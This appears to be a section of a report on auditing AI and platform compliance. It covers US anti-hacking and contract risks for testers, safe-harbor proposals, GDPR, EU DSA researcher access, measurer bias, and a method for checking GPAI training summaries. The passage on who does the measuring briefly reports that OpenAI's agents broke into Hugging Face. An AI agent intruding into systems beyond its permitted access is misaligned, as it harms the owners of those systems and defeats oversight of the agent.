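Testers often break a website's terms of service, for example by giving false details. US researchers used to worry that this was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs were academics who wanted to test whether job websites discriminated by race and gender. They planned to submit false information, as a mystery shopper checking compliance with New York's hiring law might.

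The court ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. The ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* explains that the researchers appealed anyway, because the ruling was one judge's opinion and no order stopped the government from prosecuting them. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the law doesn't apply to someone who improperly uses a computer system they are authorised to access.

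The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* interprets *Van Buren* to mean that breaking terms of service is not enough for liability under the CFAA. But the judge in *Sandvig* had noted that breaking them could still lead to civil liability, according to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020). A company could, for instance, sue for breach of contract. These rulings also don't protect testers outside the US, or anyone who gets past a password or another technical barrier. The US Copyright Office has not exempted AI research from the federal ban on circumventing digital locks, although some common testing techniques probably fall outside the ban, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

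Most people who test chatbots are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. In *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation*, Longpre and colleagues proposed that large AI developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in the public interest. The proposal covers suspensions as well as lawsuits because a company that promised only not to sue could still block an account or limit its queries. They argued that companies' own researcher programmes were no substitute, partly because these programmes were not independent of the companies' interests.

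Progress since then has been voluntary. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard statement that organisations can use to authorise good-faith AI testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The statement can only protect people who test the systems of companies that adopt it, and a company that wants to hide problems has little reason to adopt it.

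Crawling also raises data protection issues, because the GDPR covers personal data even when anyone can read it online. European researchers need a legal basis for collecting such data and should keep no more than they need. This matters more for a collection of public deep fakes or discussion threads, where a username may identify someone, than for a list of bias audits, which contain statistics about groups. A team that needs only the number of unlabelled posts can delete the posters' names.

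### Researcher access in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from very large platforms and search engines. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two kinds of access. Researchers can apply directly to a company for data that is already public, such as posts. For other data, a national regulator must vet the researchers before it requests the data on their behalf.

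With vetted access, researchers could answer questions that they can't answer with an outside test. A researcher could ask TikTok how many uploads carried a machine-readable AI mark and how many of those received a label, instead of uploading a few hundred files and counting the labels. But the research has to concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections, so a request only about compliance with the AI Act might fail.

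The process has also been slow. It opened in October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access by then. In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. If so, the first approvals came over the summer.

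In the first year of access to public data, researchers also met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. The Commission has fined X €120 million for breaching the Act's transparency rules, and the US government is supporting the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026)). Researchers whom a platform turns away may have to wait for the Commission to act, because EU case law hasn't clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act in court, as Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act*.

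Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, after the Commission designated it a very large search engine in August. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation rests on its search function, so it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. Article 40 does not cover the employers subject to New York's law or most AI developers.

### Who measures, and what they may be inclined to find

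University researchers have cheap labour and time to document their methods, but they need publishable results, and a finding that most companies ignore a law is easier to publish than a finding that most obey it. They may also choose samples for convenience, as when the New York team started from employers that hired Cornell graduates.

Campaigners and consumer groups often choose a target because they already suspect a problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announced the group's data request and also warned that Google could destroy the web traffic that reliable publishers depend on. Readers can more easily allow for a suspicion when it is stated openly, and the suspicion doesn't make the data wrong. But readers should check whether the group decided in advance what result would have cleared the company. Journalists also look for striking omissions,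 so their findings seldom show how common such omissions are.

State auditors can interview officials and read internal records, but they mainly examine how an agency does its job rather than whether companies obey the law. Companies that sell audits or bot-blocking services have a commercial reason to find violations.

A measurer that depends on the company's cooperation faces the opposite pressure. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven questions agreed with OpenAI in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They probably still saw more than anyone could have from outside the company.

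Researchers can control some of these biases more easily than they can remove them. Preregistration means publishing the list of organisations, the search rules and the criteria for a breach before collecting any data, so that nobody can adjust them to get a more newsworthy result. Blankvoort's team had some of this protection by accident. They had nearly finished their scoring framework before they found any summaries, so they could hardly have designed it to favour a particular provider.

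The New York researchers also published an archive of their evidence, and Blankvoort's team saved a PDF of each summary before scoring it. Researchers should also disclose their funding. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU already requires researchers who request platform data to do this and to be independent of commercial interests.

A right of reply is probably the best value of these safeguards. It accounts for only $360 of the $8,280 cost of the first round above, and in New York it revealed two audits that the students hadn't found. But companies with good news are more likely to answer. Blankvoort's team invited four providers to discuss their scores, and at the time of writing only the Swiss AI Initiative, which had the highest scores, had replied, confirming the problems the team had identified. Silence from the other three doesn't mean they accepted their scores.

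### Combining methods on one obligation

Combining methods suits the public summary that GPAI providers must publish, because a summary can be missing, incomplete or false. A crawler can search providers' websites and model repositories every week for the headings in the official template. It should flag anything that might be a summary, and a reviewer can then discard the wrong matches.

A reviewer then reads each candidate. Scoring all 80 known summaries in full would take about 480 hours, so it makes sense to start by checking each one for ten compulsory items, such as the crawler's name and the list of domains. At a minute per item, this would take about 13 hours in total. The team could then score 20 documents in full, some from the largest providers and some chosen at random, which would take another 120 hours.

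Finally, the team tests the claims that outsiders can check. If a provider states that its crawler respects robots.txt, the team can check this on a test site, and can use the same site for every crawler whose name providers disclose. The team can also write to providers and ask which version of Common Crawl they used, but no rule obliges providers to answer such questions from the public, so the team could not conclude anything from a failure to reply.

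An accusation that passes all three steps is much stronger than one based on a keyword search. But the process will miss many false claims, because each step misses some. Suppose the crawler finds 90% of the summaries, the reviewer picks out 80% of the false claims in them, and the tests expose half of those. The team would catch 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the false claims, so it should report its count as a minimum.

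This order doesn't work for New York's hiring law, because most employers have posted nothing to score. Researchers would do better to start with the notices that real applicants receive and the written requests they can send. If an employer confirms that it uses a covered tool, a missing audit on its website becomes evidence of a breach.
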